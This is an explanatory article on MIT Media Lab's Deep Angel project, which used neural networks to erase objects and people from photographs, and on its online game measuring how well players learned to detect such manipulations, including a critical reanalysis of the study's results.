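# Deep Angel and human detection of machine-manipulated images

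## What was Deep Angel, and how did it erase objects from photographs?

Deep Angel was a public website that used artificial intelligence to erase people and objects from photographs. The Scalable Cooperation group at the MIT Media Lab launched it in August 2018. A visitor picked a kind of object, such as a person or a dog, supplied a photograph, and got back a copy in which software had cut the object out and filled in the gap. The site also had a game, on a page headed "Detect Fakes", in which players saw two photographs and chose the one from which something had been erased. The researchers used the game to test how well people notice machine-made alterations, and found that players' accuracy rose by about ten percentage points over ten rounds.

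Iyad Rahwan led the group, which studied how technology changes human cooperation. It also looked for new ways of "scaling up cooperation", according to MIT Media Lab's *Scalable Cooperation*. On the *Deep Angel* page of his website, Rahwan credits six people with the project: Matthew Groh, Ziv Epstein, Manuel Cebrian, Nick Obradovich, Joyce Feng and himself. Groh, then a graduate student, built the software.

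Deep Angel only removed things from pictures and did not change the faces of the people who remained. This made it different from the better-known deepfake, a video, image or recording in which a neural network (a program that learns from examples) has altered or invented a person's face, voice or actions.

### A demonstration and an artwork

The team meant the site as both a public demonstration and art. In *Deep Angel*, the project's launch thread on the product-announcement site Product Hunt, Groh wrote that one goal was to give people "a taste of media manipulation" so that they would be more aware of it when they met it later. In the same thread, he called the site "a speculative design piece". His master's thesis, *The aesthetics of absence* (Groh, 2019), presents the software, the experiment and the art as parts of a single work, together with a study of the *via negativa*, the religious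 tradition of approaching God by stating what God is not.

The name Deep Angel comes from *Angelus Novus*, a print by Paul Klee, and from what the critic Walter Benjamin wrote about it in 1940. In the translation that accompanies Athens Photo Festival's *Aura Rosenberg*, Benjamin's angel faces the past and sees one long catastrophe piling up wreckage. It would like to stay and mend what is broken, but a storm drives it backwards into the future, and the storm "is what we call progress". In MIT Media Lab's *Deep Angel*, the official project page, the angel foresees the dark side of progress and wants to warn the world but cannot get a message out. The erased photographs were meant to be that message. This is a loose reading of Benjamin, whose angel has its back to the future and is not trying to warn anyone.

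The team also used the software to make a short film, *The Broken Flaneur* (a flâneur strolls about a city and watches it). In *Deep Angel*, an entry in an online gallery of AI art, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2018) explain that the film shifts the focus of a scene by removing the objects at its centre, and that their absence should reawaken curiosity about the world. The project page connects the film to companies' competition for people's attention.

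Deep Angel was a demonstration modelled on a much older practice, *damnatio memoriae*, the Latin term for erasing a person from official accounts. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice back to ancient Egyptian artefacts. Its modern examples include a photograph of Joseph Stalin standing next to Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the Soviet secret police. Yezhov was erased from the photograph after Stalin ordered his execution. Chinese retouchers also erased the "Gang of Four", whom the authorities arrested a month after Mao Zedong's death.

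Altering a photograph convincingly once took a skilled retoucher and a lot of time. In the launch thread, Groh quoted a mock courtroom speech from a 1985 issue of the *Whole Earth* catalog, in which a lawyer puts the price of one convincing black-and-white fake at a few thousand dollars. By 2018 erasing objects was far cheaper and could already be done on a phone. Product Hunt's *Daily Digest* (2018), the newsletter that announced Deep Angel on 28 August, also pointed readers to an app called TouchRetouch and an eraser inside Snapchat, but with both tools the user had to show the software what to remove. Groh noted that users of Adobe Cloak, a tool for erasing things from video, also had to mark the region manually. Deep Angel needed only a photograph and the name of an object. Because nobody had to draw an outline, a program could work through thousands of pictures unattended, and Groh wanted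 people to see that possibility.

### From a boat to open water

Groh and colleagues use a photograph of a boat on the ocean to explain the software. Deep Angel involved three neural networks, but only two processed a visitor's picture.

First the software had to find the boat. It did so by producing a mask, the outline of the pixels that belong to the object to be erased. In the paper's notation, a network *G* takes the image *X* and the name of a class of object *y*, here "boat", and returns the mask:

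X̂ = G(X, y)

The team based *G* on Mask R-CNN, a published method for locating objects in an image and tracing their shapes. It was trained on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined and labelled, and could recognise 60 classes of object. *G* produced a mask, or outline, for every object it recognised, such as a boat and the sailor aboard it, and the software then kept only the masks that matched *y*. The outlines had to be precise, because any leftover edge of the object would reveal the erasure. Mask R-CNN computes its description of an image on a grid much coarser than the pixels, so a step called RoIAlign estimates values between the grid points from the nearest ones, which keeps the outline aligned with the object.

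Next the software deleted everything inside the mask. That left a boat-shaped hole, and a second network, *I*, filled it:

Z = I(X̂, X)

Inpainting fills a missing part of an image with plausible content. The team built *I* on DeepFill, a published inpainting method, and on MIT Places 2, a collection of photographs of scenes. DeepFill uses "dilated" filters, which sample pixels at spaced intervals, so the network can use water well away from the hull as well as the pixels at the edge of the hole. The output *Z* is a guess from context at roughly what the ocean might have looked like without the boat. It could not recover a swimmer hidden behind the boat, because the photograph contains no information about the swimmer.

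The third network, the discriminator *D*, was used only in training, before any visitor arrived. It and the inpainter, *I*, formed a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks are trained against each other, one producing images and the other judging whether they look real. The training started from intact scene photographs with holes cut in them at random. *I* filled the holes, *D* rated how genuine the result looked, and the training procedure used those ratings to adjust *I* towards fillings that *D* would rate as genuine. *D* trained at the same time, so the standard kept rising. Nobody had to describe what water or grass looks like, because the photographs supplied the examples. A picture that *D* rated highly might still not convince a person, and the detection game tested whether it would.

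Other researchers had already published Mask R-CNN, DeepFill and the GAN method, and had assembled both image collections, before Deep Angel. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) call their architecture "bespoke" in *Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media*, the journal version of the paper, a word that describes how the parts were combined better than it describes the parts themselves. The team's contribution was to pass a mask, chosen by the name of an object, straight to an inpainter, and to make the whole process work as a website that anyone could use. The site ran this process on a single graphics card, an Nvidia Titan X. When about 5,000 people visited in one day just after the launch, some were told to try again in an hour.

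### Where it failed

Groh and colleagues wrote that plausible removals were "relatively rare" and came only when the object took up a small part of the picture and the background was natural and uncluttered. A distant boat on open sea is close to the ideal case, while a person filling half the frame in a furnished room is close to the worst, since the inpainter has a larger hole to fill and less of the surrounding image to work from.

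The inpainter left a blur when it lacked enough context. The team called this "mean collapse", in which the filled pixels move towards the average colour of their surroundings. Groh told a user that it happened especially with backgrounds unlike those in the training photographs, and that dark pictures, very large objects and objects at the edge of the frame often came out "ghostly". The user liked the effect and wanted to make art with it.

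Bob Rankin, who writes a consumer technology newsletter, was less impressed. For *Can MIT's AI Make You Disappear?*, published on Ask Bob Rankin on 29 August 2018, he asked the site to remove an umbrella from a photograph of a girl beside a pond. The site rebuilt the pond fairly well but erased the girl along with the umbrella. In a second picture, it removed a dog but left what looked to him like brown crayon. The girl probably disappeared because the mask covered too much, whereas the crayon effect looks like mean collapse in the inpainter.

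Even a good mask covered only the object, not its effects on the scene, so a person's shadow could remain on the ground after the person was erased. The team drew on this when they later exhibited Deep Angel under the title *Shadows Left Behind*. Groh and colleagues also point out that the model often left marks of its own that people could learn to recognise. Players who improved at the detection game may therefore have learned to spot this model's marks rather than how to detect manipulated images in general.

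### What visitors erased, and whose photographs

Between August 2018 and May 2019, 110,000 people visited the site. Of these users, 23 per cent were from the United States, 9 per cent from France and 9 per cent from the United Kingdom. Visitors uploaded 18,152 different images from their phones and computers, and had the site fetch another 12,580 from Instagram.

Visitors mostly erased people. Groh and colleagues count 13,450 selections of "person" for uploaded images, about eleven times as many as for cars, which came second. For Instagram, the count was 6,944, compared with 725 for cats. The website's design may partly explain this. The usage table has an "Order" column that seems to give each object's place in the site's menu, and "person" was first. Elephants, listed fourth, were selected more often than bicycles, though visitors probably had few elephants to remove. But menu position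 cannot explain the wide gap between people and dogs, which were second on the menu.

Visitors could also enter the name of any public Instagram account, whether or not it was their own, and the site copied the account's three most recent pictures and erased the chosen object from each. Of the account names that visitors entered, 88 per cent were unique, so the site copied pictures from thousands of accounts rather than mostly from a few celebrities.

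Within days of the launch, Rankin asked how the owners of those pictures would feel. They had made their work public, he wrote, but had they expected anyone to remove people from it? The team had foreseen at least the legal questions and retained the Cyberlaw Clinic, a technology law clinic of Harvard Law School and the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In 2019, Groh and colleagues described the clinic's task as advice and support throughout the experiment, but in 2021 they mentioned only advice on copyright protection of manipulated images. They did not report in either version what the clinic advised, or that anyone asked the account holders.

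MIT's committee on research with human subjects approved the study on 26 July 2018, about a month before the launch. Groh and colleagues mention the approval where they describe the detection game, but they do not discuss consent from the people in uploaded photographs in either version of the paper. Copyright normally belongs to the photographer, so advice about it does little for someone whose picture was taken by a friend and uploaded by a stranger.

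Rankin joked that he could have used Deep Angel to remove the parking meter from photographs he had just submitted to fight a parking ticket. In the launch thread, a user asked whether the site could mark its output or keep a register of erasures. Groh replied that the team was saving image hashes, short codes computed from a picture that allow a later check for a match. He conceded that a forger could change an image just enough to avoid a match, and that AI could also erase a visible flag. His preferred remedy was "healthy skepticism" among viewers, which partly explains why the site also had a game for detecting fakes.

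### AI Spirits and after

On launch day Ryan Hoover, the founder of Product Hunt, asked for an app that would do the reverse and add a missing friend to a party photograph. Groh answered that something similar was coming. This was AI Spirits, an art project from the same year that put ghostly figures into pictures.

To run the erasure in reverse, the team took 5,634 uploaded images in which visitors had chosen to remove people and picked out by eye the 1,000 best removals. They then trained an existing image-to-image network, pix2pixHD, with each erased picture as input and its original as the target, so that the network learned what sort of shape tends to belong where. It could not restore the actual people, but it produced blurry resemblances of them, and could do the same in photographs it had never processed in training. Mark Wilson of Fast Company, whom MIT News quotes, thought the system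 worked well because it put its figures where the brain expects them, such as on a forest path, and not floating in the air. The makers of AI Art Online's *AI Spirits* (2018) describe the work as a commemoration of "those missing via algorithmic omission".

AI Spirits and Deep Angel both appeared in the online gallery of a creativity workshop at NeurIPS 2018, a large machine-learning conference. *The Broken Flaneur* went to a workshop on fashion and art in Munich, and Deep Angel went to the Ars Electronica festival in September 2019. The MIT Museum also showed Deep Angel in an exhibition called "True or False". GBH News' *Spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that the museum had a game of the same name on display in January 2026, now with deepfake video clips.

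The project is over. Rahwan dates it to 2018–2019, the MIT Media Lab lists it among its archived projects, and the Scalable Cooperation group is no longer active. Rahwan went on to direct a centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. It is unclear whether the website still works, as the Media Lab's project page still gives its address in the present tense and lists no closing date.

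Erasing objects from photographs, as Deep Angel did, has since become an ordinary feature of consumer software. A student project at Brown University by Li, Lu and colleagues describes how Google's Magic Eraser lets people select an object in a photograph on their phone and fills in the background automatically. In *Altered Narratives*, a series of paintings he began in 2024, Rahwan notes that common image-editing programs can now do what Deep Angel did. The paintings show famous photographs of the moon landing with the astronauts removed. Rahwan left a shadow or a ghost where each astronaut stood to record how crude the early software was.

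## What did the detection game measure, and how much did players improve?

Before Deep Angel, the few studies that tested people on doctored photographs found that they did only somewhat better than chance. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed 707 volunteers ten photographs each. Nightingale had altered half of them by hand, for example by whitening teeth, removing part of a bridge or turning a shadow the wrong way. The volunteers judged 66 per cent of the photographs correctly, where guessing would give 50, but located only 45 per cent of the alterations. A second experiment with new photographs gave 62 per cent correct judgements. Schetinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images*, accepted the answer "altered" only if the volunteer also clicked on valid evidence.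 Accuracy over 17,208 answers was 58 per cent. Volunteers found erasures hardest to detect, catching 38.5 per cent of them, against 59.4 per cent of pictures with something pasted in from another photograph. Nightingale and colleagues gave volunteers their results only at the end, and Schetinger and colleagues never revealed which answers were right, because they thought it would compromise the study. So neither study could show whether people improve when they learn what they missed after each picture. Groh and colleagues built the detection game around that kind of feedback.

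### A round of the game

Each pair of photographs appeared with the question, "Which image has something removed by Deep Angel?" After the player picked one, the site revealed the alteration, and the player could try another pair or stop. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. With only two options, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time on average.

The altered photograph was one of 440 that visitors had made with the site's eraser and submitted for public sharing. The other was one of 5,008 unaltered photographs from the MS-COCO collection. The two showed different scenes, so players could not compare an altered photograph with its original. Players did not have to say what was missing or where.

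Unlike asking about pictures one at a time, a forced choice removes the effect of a person's general trust in photographs. Holmes, Banks and Farid (2016), in *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits*, found that people who had to label faces as photographs or computer graphics were strongly biased towards "photograph". A second group, which first looked at 20 labelled examples, was about 80 per cent accurate. But the examples mainly reduced the bias, which fell from 2.46 to 1.51 on a scale where 1 means no bias. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, rose only from 1.64 to 1.73. In an ordinary round of the detection game, exactly one picture was altered, so a player gained nothing by becoming more suspicious of pictures in general.

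Pairs are also easier to judge than single pictures, because the player can notice something wrong in one photograph or something convincingly right in the other. Nightingale and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.80 in their first experiment, which by the standard formula of signal detection theory would give about 71 per cent correct on pairs, compared with 66 per cent on single pictures. Scores from the game are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones, especially not with the 38.5 per cent for erasures, which required a click in the right place.

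### Why the order of the pictures matters

Image position is where a pair falls in a player's sequence, such as first or tenth. The site drew both photographs at random for every round, regardless of what the player had already seen, so any altered photograph was as likely to appear in a player's tenth round as in the first. On average, each altered photograph appeared 35 times in a player's first round and 15 times in a player's tenth. The second number is lower because many players had stopped by then.

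The site showed the pairs in random order, so the first and tenth pairs were equally hard on average. If everyone had seen the same ten pairs in the same order, a higher score on the tenth could simply have meant that it was an easy pair. With random order, if the same people do better on the tenth pair than on the first, the cause must be something about having played nine rounds, although randomising the order cannot show which part of those rounds helped.

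### The players and their scores

Between August 2018 and May 2019, the site recorded 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Players did not sign in, so Groh and colleagues treated each address as one person. A family sharing a connection would therefore count as one player, and someone who played at home and at work would count as two. If anything, both errors should make the improvement look smaller, because sharing a connection can put a beginner late in an address's sequence of guesses, and switching connections can put an experienced player at the start of a new one.

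The median player made 8 guesses, and the middle half of players made between 3 and 18. Players were correct in 86 per cent of all guesses, and they identified most of the altered photographs more than 90 per cent of the time.

In the main result, the 7,576 players who made at least ten guesses chose correctly on 78 per cent of first pairs and 88 per cent of tenth pairs, after which accuracy levelled off. Players took 74 seconds on average to judge ten pairs, or about seven seconds a pair, whereas Nightingale's volunteers had typically spent half a minute on a single photograph.

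The improvement from 78 to 88 per cent is ten percentage points, though the journal version of the paper gives it as "10%". Errors fell from 22 in a hundred to 12. These scores understate the change because they include lucky guesses. If a player either sees the alteration or guesses blindly, a score of 78 per cent means that players saw it 56 per cent of the time and guessed right on half of the rest. A score of 88 per cent means that they saw it 76 per cent of the time. Real players also have hunches, so this is only a rough correction, but it suggests that the ten-point gain is not small.

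### Two models of the improvement

Groh and colleagues estimated the learning rate, which is how fast accuracy rises with image position, in two ways. The first model fits a single curve:

y_ij = αX_ij + β log(T_ij) + μ_i + ν_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is 1 if player *j* was right about altered image *i* and 0 if not, and T_ij is the image position at which the player saw that image. X_ij is other measured characteristics, and ε_ij is what the model doesn't explain. Since the outcome is 0 or 1, a coefficient of 0.01 means a correct answer is one percentage point more likely. β is the learning rate, and using the logarithm means assuming that every doubling of image position adds the same amount to the chance of a correct answer.

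The terms μ_i and ν_j are fixed effects, separate constants for each altered image and each player. They account for differences in how easy the removals are to spot and how good players are from the start. β therefore measures change within a player's own sequence. Without the player constants, average accuracy could climb even if nobody improved, because weaker players gave up sooner.

The second model makes no assumption about the shape of the improvement. In the form that matches the published estimates, it is:

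y_ij = αX_ij + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃ + … + β₁₀P₁₀ + β₁₁P₁₁ + μ_i + ν_j + ε_ij

P₂ is 1 for a player's second pair and 0 otherwise, P₃ does the same for the third, and so on up to P₁₁, which covers every pair after the tenth. The first pair is the baseline and has no term, so β₁₀ is the gain from the first pair to the tenth.

Groh and colleagues ran both models four times, each time on a narrower set of guesses. The gains below are in percentage points relative to the first pair.

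| | All guesses | Players with 10+ guesses, no control images | Also no repeated images | Also only very high-quality removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of guesses | 242,216 | 192,665 | 172,434 | 55,692 |
| Accuracy on first image | 73% | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| Accuracy on tenth image | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Coefficient of log(image position) | 0.0261 | 0.0259 | 0.0259 | 0.0255 |
| Gain by second pair | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
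| Gain by fifth pair | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Gain by tenth pair | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| Gain after tenth pair | 11.1 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 9.9 |

The first column includes control images, from which the software had removed nothing. Excluding these images and everyone who made fewer than ten guesses raises accuracy on the first image from 73 to 78 per cent but leaves accuracy on the tenth at 88 per cent. Controls should have been equally common at both positions, so most of that change probably comes from excluding the players who left early, who were worse at the game. The 15-point difference between 73 and 88 per cent therefore probably overstates how much players learned.

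The site drew pictures with replacement, so a persistent player would eventually see the same altered photograph again and could remember the answer. The third column excludes these repeats, about 20,000 guesses or a tenth of the total, and its estimates are hardly different. The early estimates could not have changed much, because with 440 altered photographs in the pool, the chance that a player's tenth was one of the previous nine is about 2 per cent.

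### Six points or eleven?

The two models seem to give conflicting estimates of how much players improved. The logarithmic coefficient in the second column is 0.0259, which implies a gain by the tenth pair of 0.0259 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 6 percentage points. The separate estimate for the tenth pair, based on the same guesses, is nearly twice as large, at 11.4 points.

The reason is that accuracy almost stopped rising after the first ten rounds, and one curve had to fit both stretches. A group of 7,576 players can have made at most 75,760 guesses in their first ten rounds, so at least three-fifths of the guesses in that column came later. With a coefficient of 0.0259, the curve adds 1.8 points for each doubling of image position, whether from the first pair to the second or from the twentieth to the fortieth. It is therefore too flat at the start, where accuracy rose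 5.7 points from the first pair to the second, and too steep later, where all the pairs after the tenth averaged only 0.8 points above the tenth.

A further set of regressions supports this explanation. Groh and colleagues compared kinds of image and player using only each player's first ten guesses. The logarithmic coefficients were between 0.037 and 0.057, which would mean a gain of roughly 8 to 13 points by the tenth pair. The separate estimates are the better guide to the size of the gain over ten rounds, and they agree with the plain averages of 78 and 88 per cent to within about a point.

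In the second model, half of the gain over the first ten pairs, 5.7 of 11.4 points, had come by the second pair, after the player had seen a single answer revealed. The standard error on that estimate is 0.6 points, so the early jump is not noise. The third pair added 1.8 points and the fourth 1.4. The total reached 9.8 by the fifth pair, and the next five together added only 1.6. Groh and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of one point for each of the first ten guesses, which is about right only as an average.

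In the 2019 preprint, Groh and colleagues wrote that accuracy rose "fairly linearly" over the first ten images. By 2021 they had changed this to "rapidly", which fits their estimates better. Accuracy jumped by nearly six points after one answer, which may be from seeing what an erasure looks like, or partly from working out what the task was.

### Good removals and bad ones

Some of the erasures were so clumsy that players hardly needed practice to find them. To check whether these images explained the result, Groh and colleagues afterward hired an outside party to rate each altered image as high or low quality, based on whether the software had left large, noticeable flaws.

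Players' accuracy on low-quality removals rose from 82 per cent on the first image to 94 per cent on the tenth. High-quality removals were harder throughout, with accuracy rising from 75 to 83 per cent. The difference between the two learning rates was not statistically significant.

Leftover shadows could reveal even a highly rated erasure, but they may have helped players less than expected. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019), people did better when the errors were larger but still performed poorly across seven experiments.

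The last column of the regression table, which includes only very high-quality removals, is the strictest of the four checks. Players still gained 10.1 points by the tenth pair, so they were learning more than how to spot smears. The gain was slower, though, at 3.8 points by the second pair instead of 5.7. These removals also account for only about a third of the guesses in the previous column. The headline accuracy of 88 per cent therefore depends a good deal on how many poor removals were in the pool, and it would have been lower with better software.

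## Had the players learned to see manipulation?

Groh and colleagues concluded that the players had learned to see manipulation, and that people learn this by seeing altered photographs and finding out after each guess which one was altered. In the preprint they went further and suggested that the ability to detect fakes "may increase alongside the prevalence of such media online". In both versions they warned that holding back research on image-generating AI could leave society unprepared. Because the pictures came in random order, something about playing the game must have raised the scores. But players of this game could have got better at picking the right photograph without getting any better at seeing erasures.

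### Two sources of photographs

In every ordinary pair, the altered photograph was a visitor's upload and the unaltered one came from MS-COCO. The two sources contain different kinds of pictures. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted cluttered everyday scenes. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and tried to avoid neat pictures of one large object and standard scenic views, which commonly lack people. Their photographs contain 7.7 labelled objects on average. Visitors to Deep Angel mostly chose pictures of people and then had the people erased.

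Players could have improved by learning what Deep Angel pictures tend to look like, without learning to detect manipulation. Suppose a player's first pair shows a kitchen full of bowls, chairs and a dog, and an empty mountain path. The player picks the kitchen as the manipulated image, and the site reveals that a hiker was removed from the path. The next pair shows a crowded bus stop and a quiet beach. The player sees nothing wrong with either, but correctly picks the beach because there is nobody on it. This player would be just as suspicious of a genuine photograph of an empty beach. Instagram filters or the look of recent phone cameras may also have helped players identify uploads.

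By a rough calculation, sensing which photograph looked like an upload could account for the entire ten-point gain. Players scored 78 per cent on the first pair, which, corrected for blind guesses, means they saw 56 per cent of the erasures. If they never got better at seeing erasures, they could still score 88 per cent on the tenth pair by guessing right in 73 per cent of the remaining cases instead of 50.

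Nobody seems to have measured how easily people could tell these two sources apart. The nearest evidence is a test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), in which 20 machine-learning researchers sorted single images by which of three large collections they came from. They could browse labelled examples without a time limit. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and 85 per cent for a neural network. They used clues such as white backgrounds, scenery and the presence of people. The researchers' ability to identify sources was weaker than the calculation requires, although a player in the detection game saw two photographs and only needed to recognise one of them. Source clues are probably a more plausible explanation for some of the gain than for all of it.

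The fixed effects in the regressions do not remove this problem, because they are constant from round to round. A player who learns what uploads look like does better in the tenth round than in the first, and that improvement becomes part of the estimated learning rate, together with any real progress at seeing erasures. Keeping only very high-quality removals doesn't help either, because players can still recognize an upload when the erasure is flawless.

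Groh and colleagues suggested that players might have learned to recognise which images are "conducive to plausible object removals", but they did not connect this to the difference between the two sources. That connection is an inference from their description of the game, not a published finding.

It may be possible to check this with existing data. Groh and colleagues do not explain where the control images, which had nothing removed, came from. If they were visitors' uploads, a growing tendency to pick them over MS-COCO photographs would show that players were learning to recognise the source. Groh lists the data and replication code publicly on his GitHub page, mattgroh.

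### What a single answer can teach

Half of the gain over ten pairs appeared after a single round. Many visitors presumably arrived not knowing whether an object "removed by Deep Angel" would leave a hole, a blur or no trace at all, and they could learn this from one answer. *The Rapid Emergence of Stimulus Specific Perceptual Learning* explains that psychologists who study how perception improves with practice usually attribute gains in the first few trials to people learning what the task requires. On that view, people need several hundred trials or more to get better at seeing the particular things they are shown.

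Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues (2024), in *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning*, tested this with 96 students, who identified faint textures from a set of ten. One group practised for only 21 trials. A day later, half of that group worked with the same textures and half with new ones. Both halves did better than at the start, and about equally well, so there was no sign that they had learned anything about the particular textures they practised with. After 105 practice trials, students who kept the same textures had a clear advantage over those given new ones. But each half of a group had only 12 students, and the advantage grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of practice trials. Bennett and colleagues therefore think that people may start learning about the images right away, while they are still learning the task.

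Learning the task and learning to see manipulation are hard to separate in the detection game, even in principle. Players who find out that erasures leave a smeared patch have learned the task, but they have also learned something true about pictures that Deep Angel made. Working out only that the question is about something missing teaches them nothing about manipulation. Clear instructions and one worked example might have taught players both the aim of the task and the smeared patch before the first round. If so, playing the game would have added closer to six points than eleven.

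### No group without feedback

Every player saw the answer after every guess, so exposure to altered pictures, practice at comparing photographs and feedback all increased together. No analysis of the scores can separate them. Groh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future research to distinguish the effects of practice, feedback and "awareness that anything is manipulated at all".

Awareness is the easiest of these to assess. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, a study of passport pictures that blend two faces, people told only to look for images that "don't look quite right" did no better than chance. In training, when they knew that one of two pictures was always genuine, they were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The tasks differed in other ways too, but knowing that there is a fake to find probably helps a great deal. Players of the detection game, though, could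 already learn this from the question above the first pair, so awareness can help explain why they started at 78 per cent, but not why they improved.

Feedback matters more for what Groh and colleagues want to conclude. Someone scrolling through social media may see a photograph with an object erased, but usually nobody tells them it was manipulated. Groh and colleagues reply that news coverage of well-known fakes, such as the altered videos of Nancy Pelosi and Mark Zuckerberg, "serves as feedback to everyone". That coverage gives feedback on only a handful of cases, whereas players of the game got an answer about every seven seconds.

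In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that Deep Angel lacked, using writing instead of images. They gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o, and randomly assigned them to get feedback after each pair or only at the end. People with immediate feedback were right 65.1 per cent of the time, against 55.4 per cent for the others. Since both groups judged the same kind of pairs, the difference of nearly ten points is due to the feedback. The passages in each pair were also much better matched than Deep Angel's photographs, because GPT-4o continued the first part of a text and the human passage came from the second part of the same text.

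Experiments on vision give mixed results about whether people can learn without feedback. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning for Hard Compared to Easy Training*, Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013) had seven people judge patterns of dots without telling them whether they were right, and found no significant improvement. In *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence*, people reliably got better at a motion task only when they had feedback. But that paper also cites experiments in which people learned without feedback from a mixture of easy trials, with about 85 per cent accuracy, and difficult ones, with about 65 per cent. When people are usually right, their own answers can partly replace feedback. Deep Angel also mixed easier and harder images, with first-round accuracy of 82 per cent on poor removals and 75 per cent on good ones, so its players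 might have learned something from exposure alone.

Researchers who only want to measure detection now sometimes design their studies to avoid this effect. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people got feedback on four practice pictures but not on the 20 test pictures. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) set out to measure the effect in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. Their experiment on AI-generated images, with 1,200 Americans, included a control group and a group that only practised with feedback. They thought ten practice trials might have been too few. Deep Angel's players had nearly stopped improving after ten rounds, which may mean they had something simpler to learn.

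### Who the players were

Players chose to visit a website about fakes, and fewer than half made ten guesses. The main result therefore describes people who liked the game enough to continue, perhaps because they were improving.

Treating each IP address as a person is a bigger problem for the comparison between phones and computers than for the main result. A phone usually gets a new address when it moves from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network, and its owner then counts as a beginner again.

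### Do people learn best from subtle fakes?

Groh and colleagues write in the key insights at the start of the printed article that performance "improves more after being exposed to subtle manipulations than blatant ones". They base this claim on comparisons of learning rates between kinds of picture and kinds of player. The table below shows differences in the coefficient of log(image position), where a plus sign means accuracy rose faster for the group named first.

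| Comparison | Where accuracy rose faster | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality or low-quality removals | No clear difference over ten rounds; low-quality over the first five | No |
| Low-entropy or high-entropy pictures | Low-entropy (+0.0138) | At 10% |
| Small or large erased area | Large (−0.0190) | At 5% |
| Pictures that players found hard or easy | No clear difference | No |
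| One or several objects erased | No clear difference | No |
| Person or another object erased | Person | At 5% |
| Phone or computer | Phone | Yes |
| First guess right or wrong | Wrong (−0.0217) | At 1% |
| Fast or slow players | No clear difference | No |

Entropy here measures how much varied detail a picture contains, so an open sky scores low and a crowded street scores high. Groh and colleagues treat both low entropy and a small erased area as signs of a subtle change, and claim that players learn "best from the most subtle manipulations". Over ten rounds, players gained about three points more on low-entropy pictures than on high-entropy ones, which supports the claim, but about four points less on small erasures than on large ones, which contradicts it. The text swaps the significance levels of these two results, making the supporting one look firmer. With nine comparisons, chance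 alone would produce about one result at the 10 per cent level. They also report no association between how hard a picture was and how fast players improved on it, which is hard to reconcile with their claim.

A bigger problem is that the claim is about how much seeing a certain kind of picture helped players improve, but these coefficients measure how much better players got at judging that kind. For example, one player in the tenth round might see an erasure on a plain beach while another sees one on a busy street. Because the site chose pictures at random, both players will on average have seen the same mix of subtle and blatant erasures in the first nine rounds, so comparing their scores cannot show which kind taught them more.

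In one analysis, Groh and colleagues found no relationship between the quality of a removal and the accuracy of the player's next answer. After a wrong guess on a high-quality removal, each additional second a player took on the next answer was associated with a 0.3-point higher chance of being right. They suggest that players do better when they slow down after such a mistake, but they call this evidence correlational. Careful people may simply be both slower and more accurate.

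The claim could still be true. Garcia and colleagues randomly assigned 16 people to train on either similar or clearly different dot patterns, then tested everyone on similar ones. Both groups improved, but those who had trained on similar patterns improved more. However, each person did 1,800 training trials with feedback over three days, which is far more training than ten photographs in 74 seconds.

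### Phones, erased people and first guesses

Phone users started 7.5 points below computer users and then caught up. Groh and colleagues suggest that zooming is easier on a phone and lets players inspect a picture more closely. But easier zooming should also help in the first round, when phone users were furthest behind. The explanation could work if people needed a round or two to start zooming, though they offer no data on who zoomed. It seems simpler to suppose that a small screen made the unfamiliar task harder at first, and that computer users had less room to improve.

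Players also improved faster on pictures with an erased person than on pictures with any other erased object. They may have become better at seeing the traces left by erasing a person. They may also have learned that Deep Angel's pictures often show a place where somebody ought to be standing, which is again the problem of the two sources.

The result for first guesses is the hardest to reconcile with the paper's text. Groh and colleagues compared players who got the first pair right with players who got the first wrong and the second right. They write that the first group "learn faster", but the coefficient is negative, which means that this group's accuracy rose about five points less over ten rounds. The successful players were probably ahead in the early rounds, and the others then caught up. In the preprint, they had written only that initially successful players "perform statistically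 better" for a few rounds and that the difference did not persist, which fits the coefficient better.

### An experiment that would decide

A modified version of the game could separate these explanations. Both photographs in a pair would come from visitors' uploads, with the ones to alter chosen at random. (In a later study of deepfake videos, Groh's team avoided differences in source by pairing each fake with its own original.) The two pictures would also need to show about the same number of people after the erasure, or players could still win by choosing the emptier one.

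The site would then randomly assign players to three groups. The first would play ten rounds with answers, the second would play ten rounds without answers, and the third would only read instructions with a single example. Everyone would then take the same test, without answers, in which they had to click where something was missing. Half of the altered test pictures would come from Deep Angel and half from a different object-removal tool.

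If the original players had mainly learned to recognise uploads, practice with answers would now help very little. If they had mainly learned what the task was, people who only read the instructions would do about as well as people who practised. Any effect of feedback would show up as a difference between the two groups that practised. If practice with answers also helped people find the other program's erasures, they would have learned something about manipulation beyond the marks Deep Angel leaves. The researchers could test the claim about subtle fakes by training half of the group that gets answers on good removals and the other half on bad ones.

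With about 800 players in each group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 83 and 88 per cent correct, even if each player judged only one test pair. The original game drew about 16,000 players in nine months.

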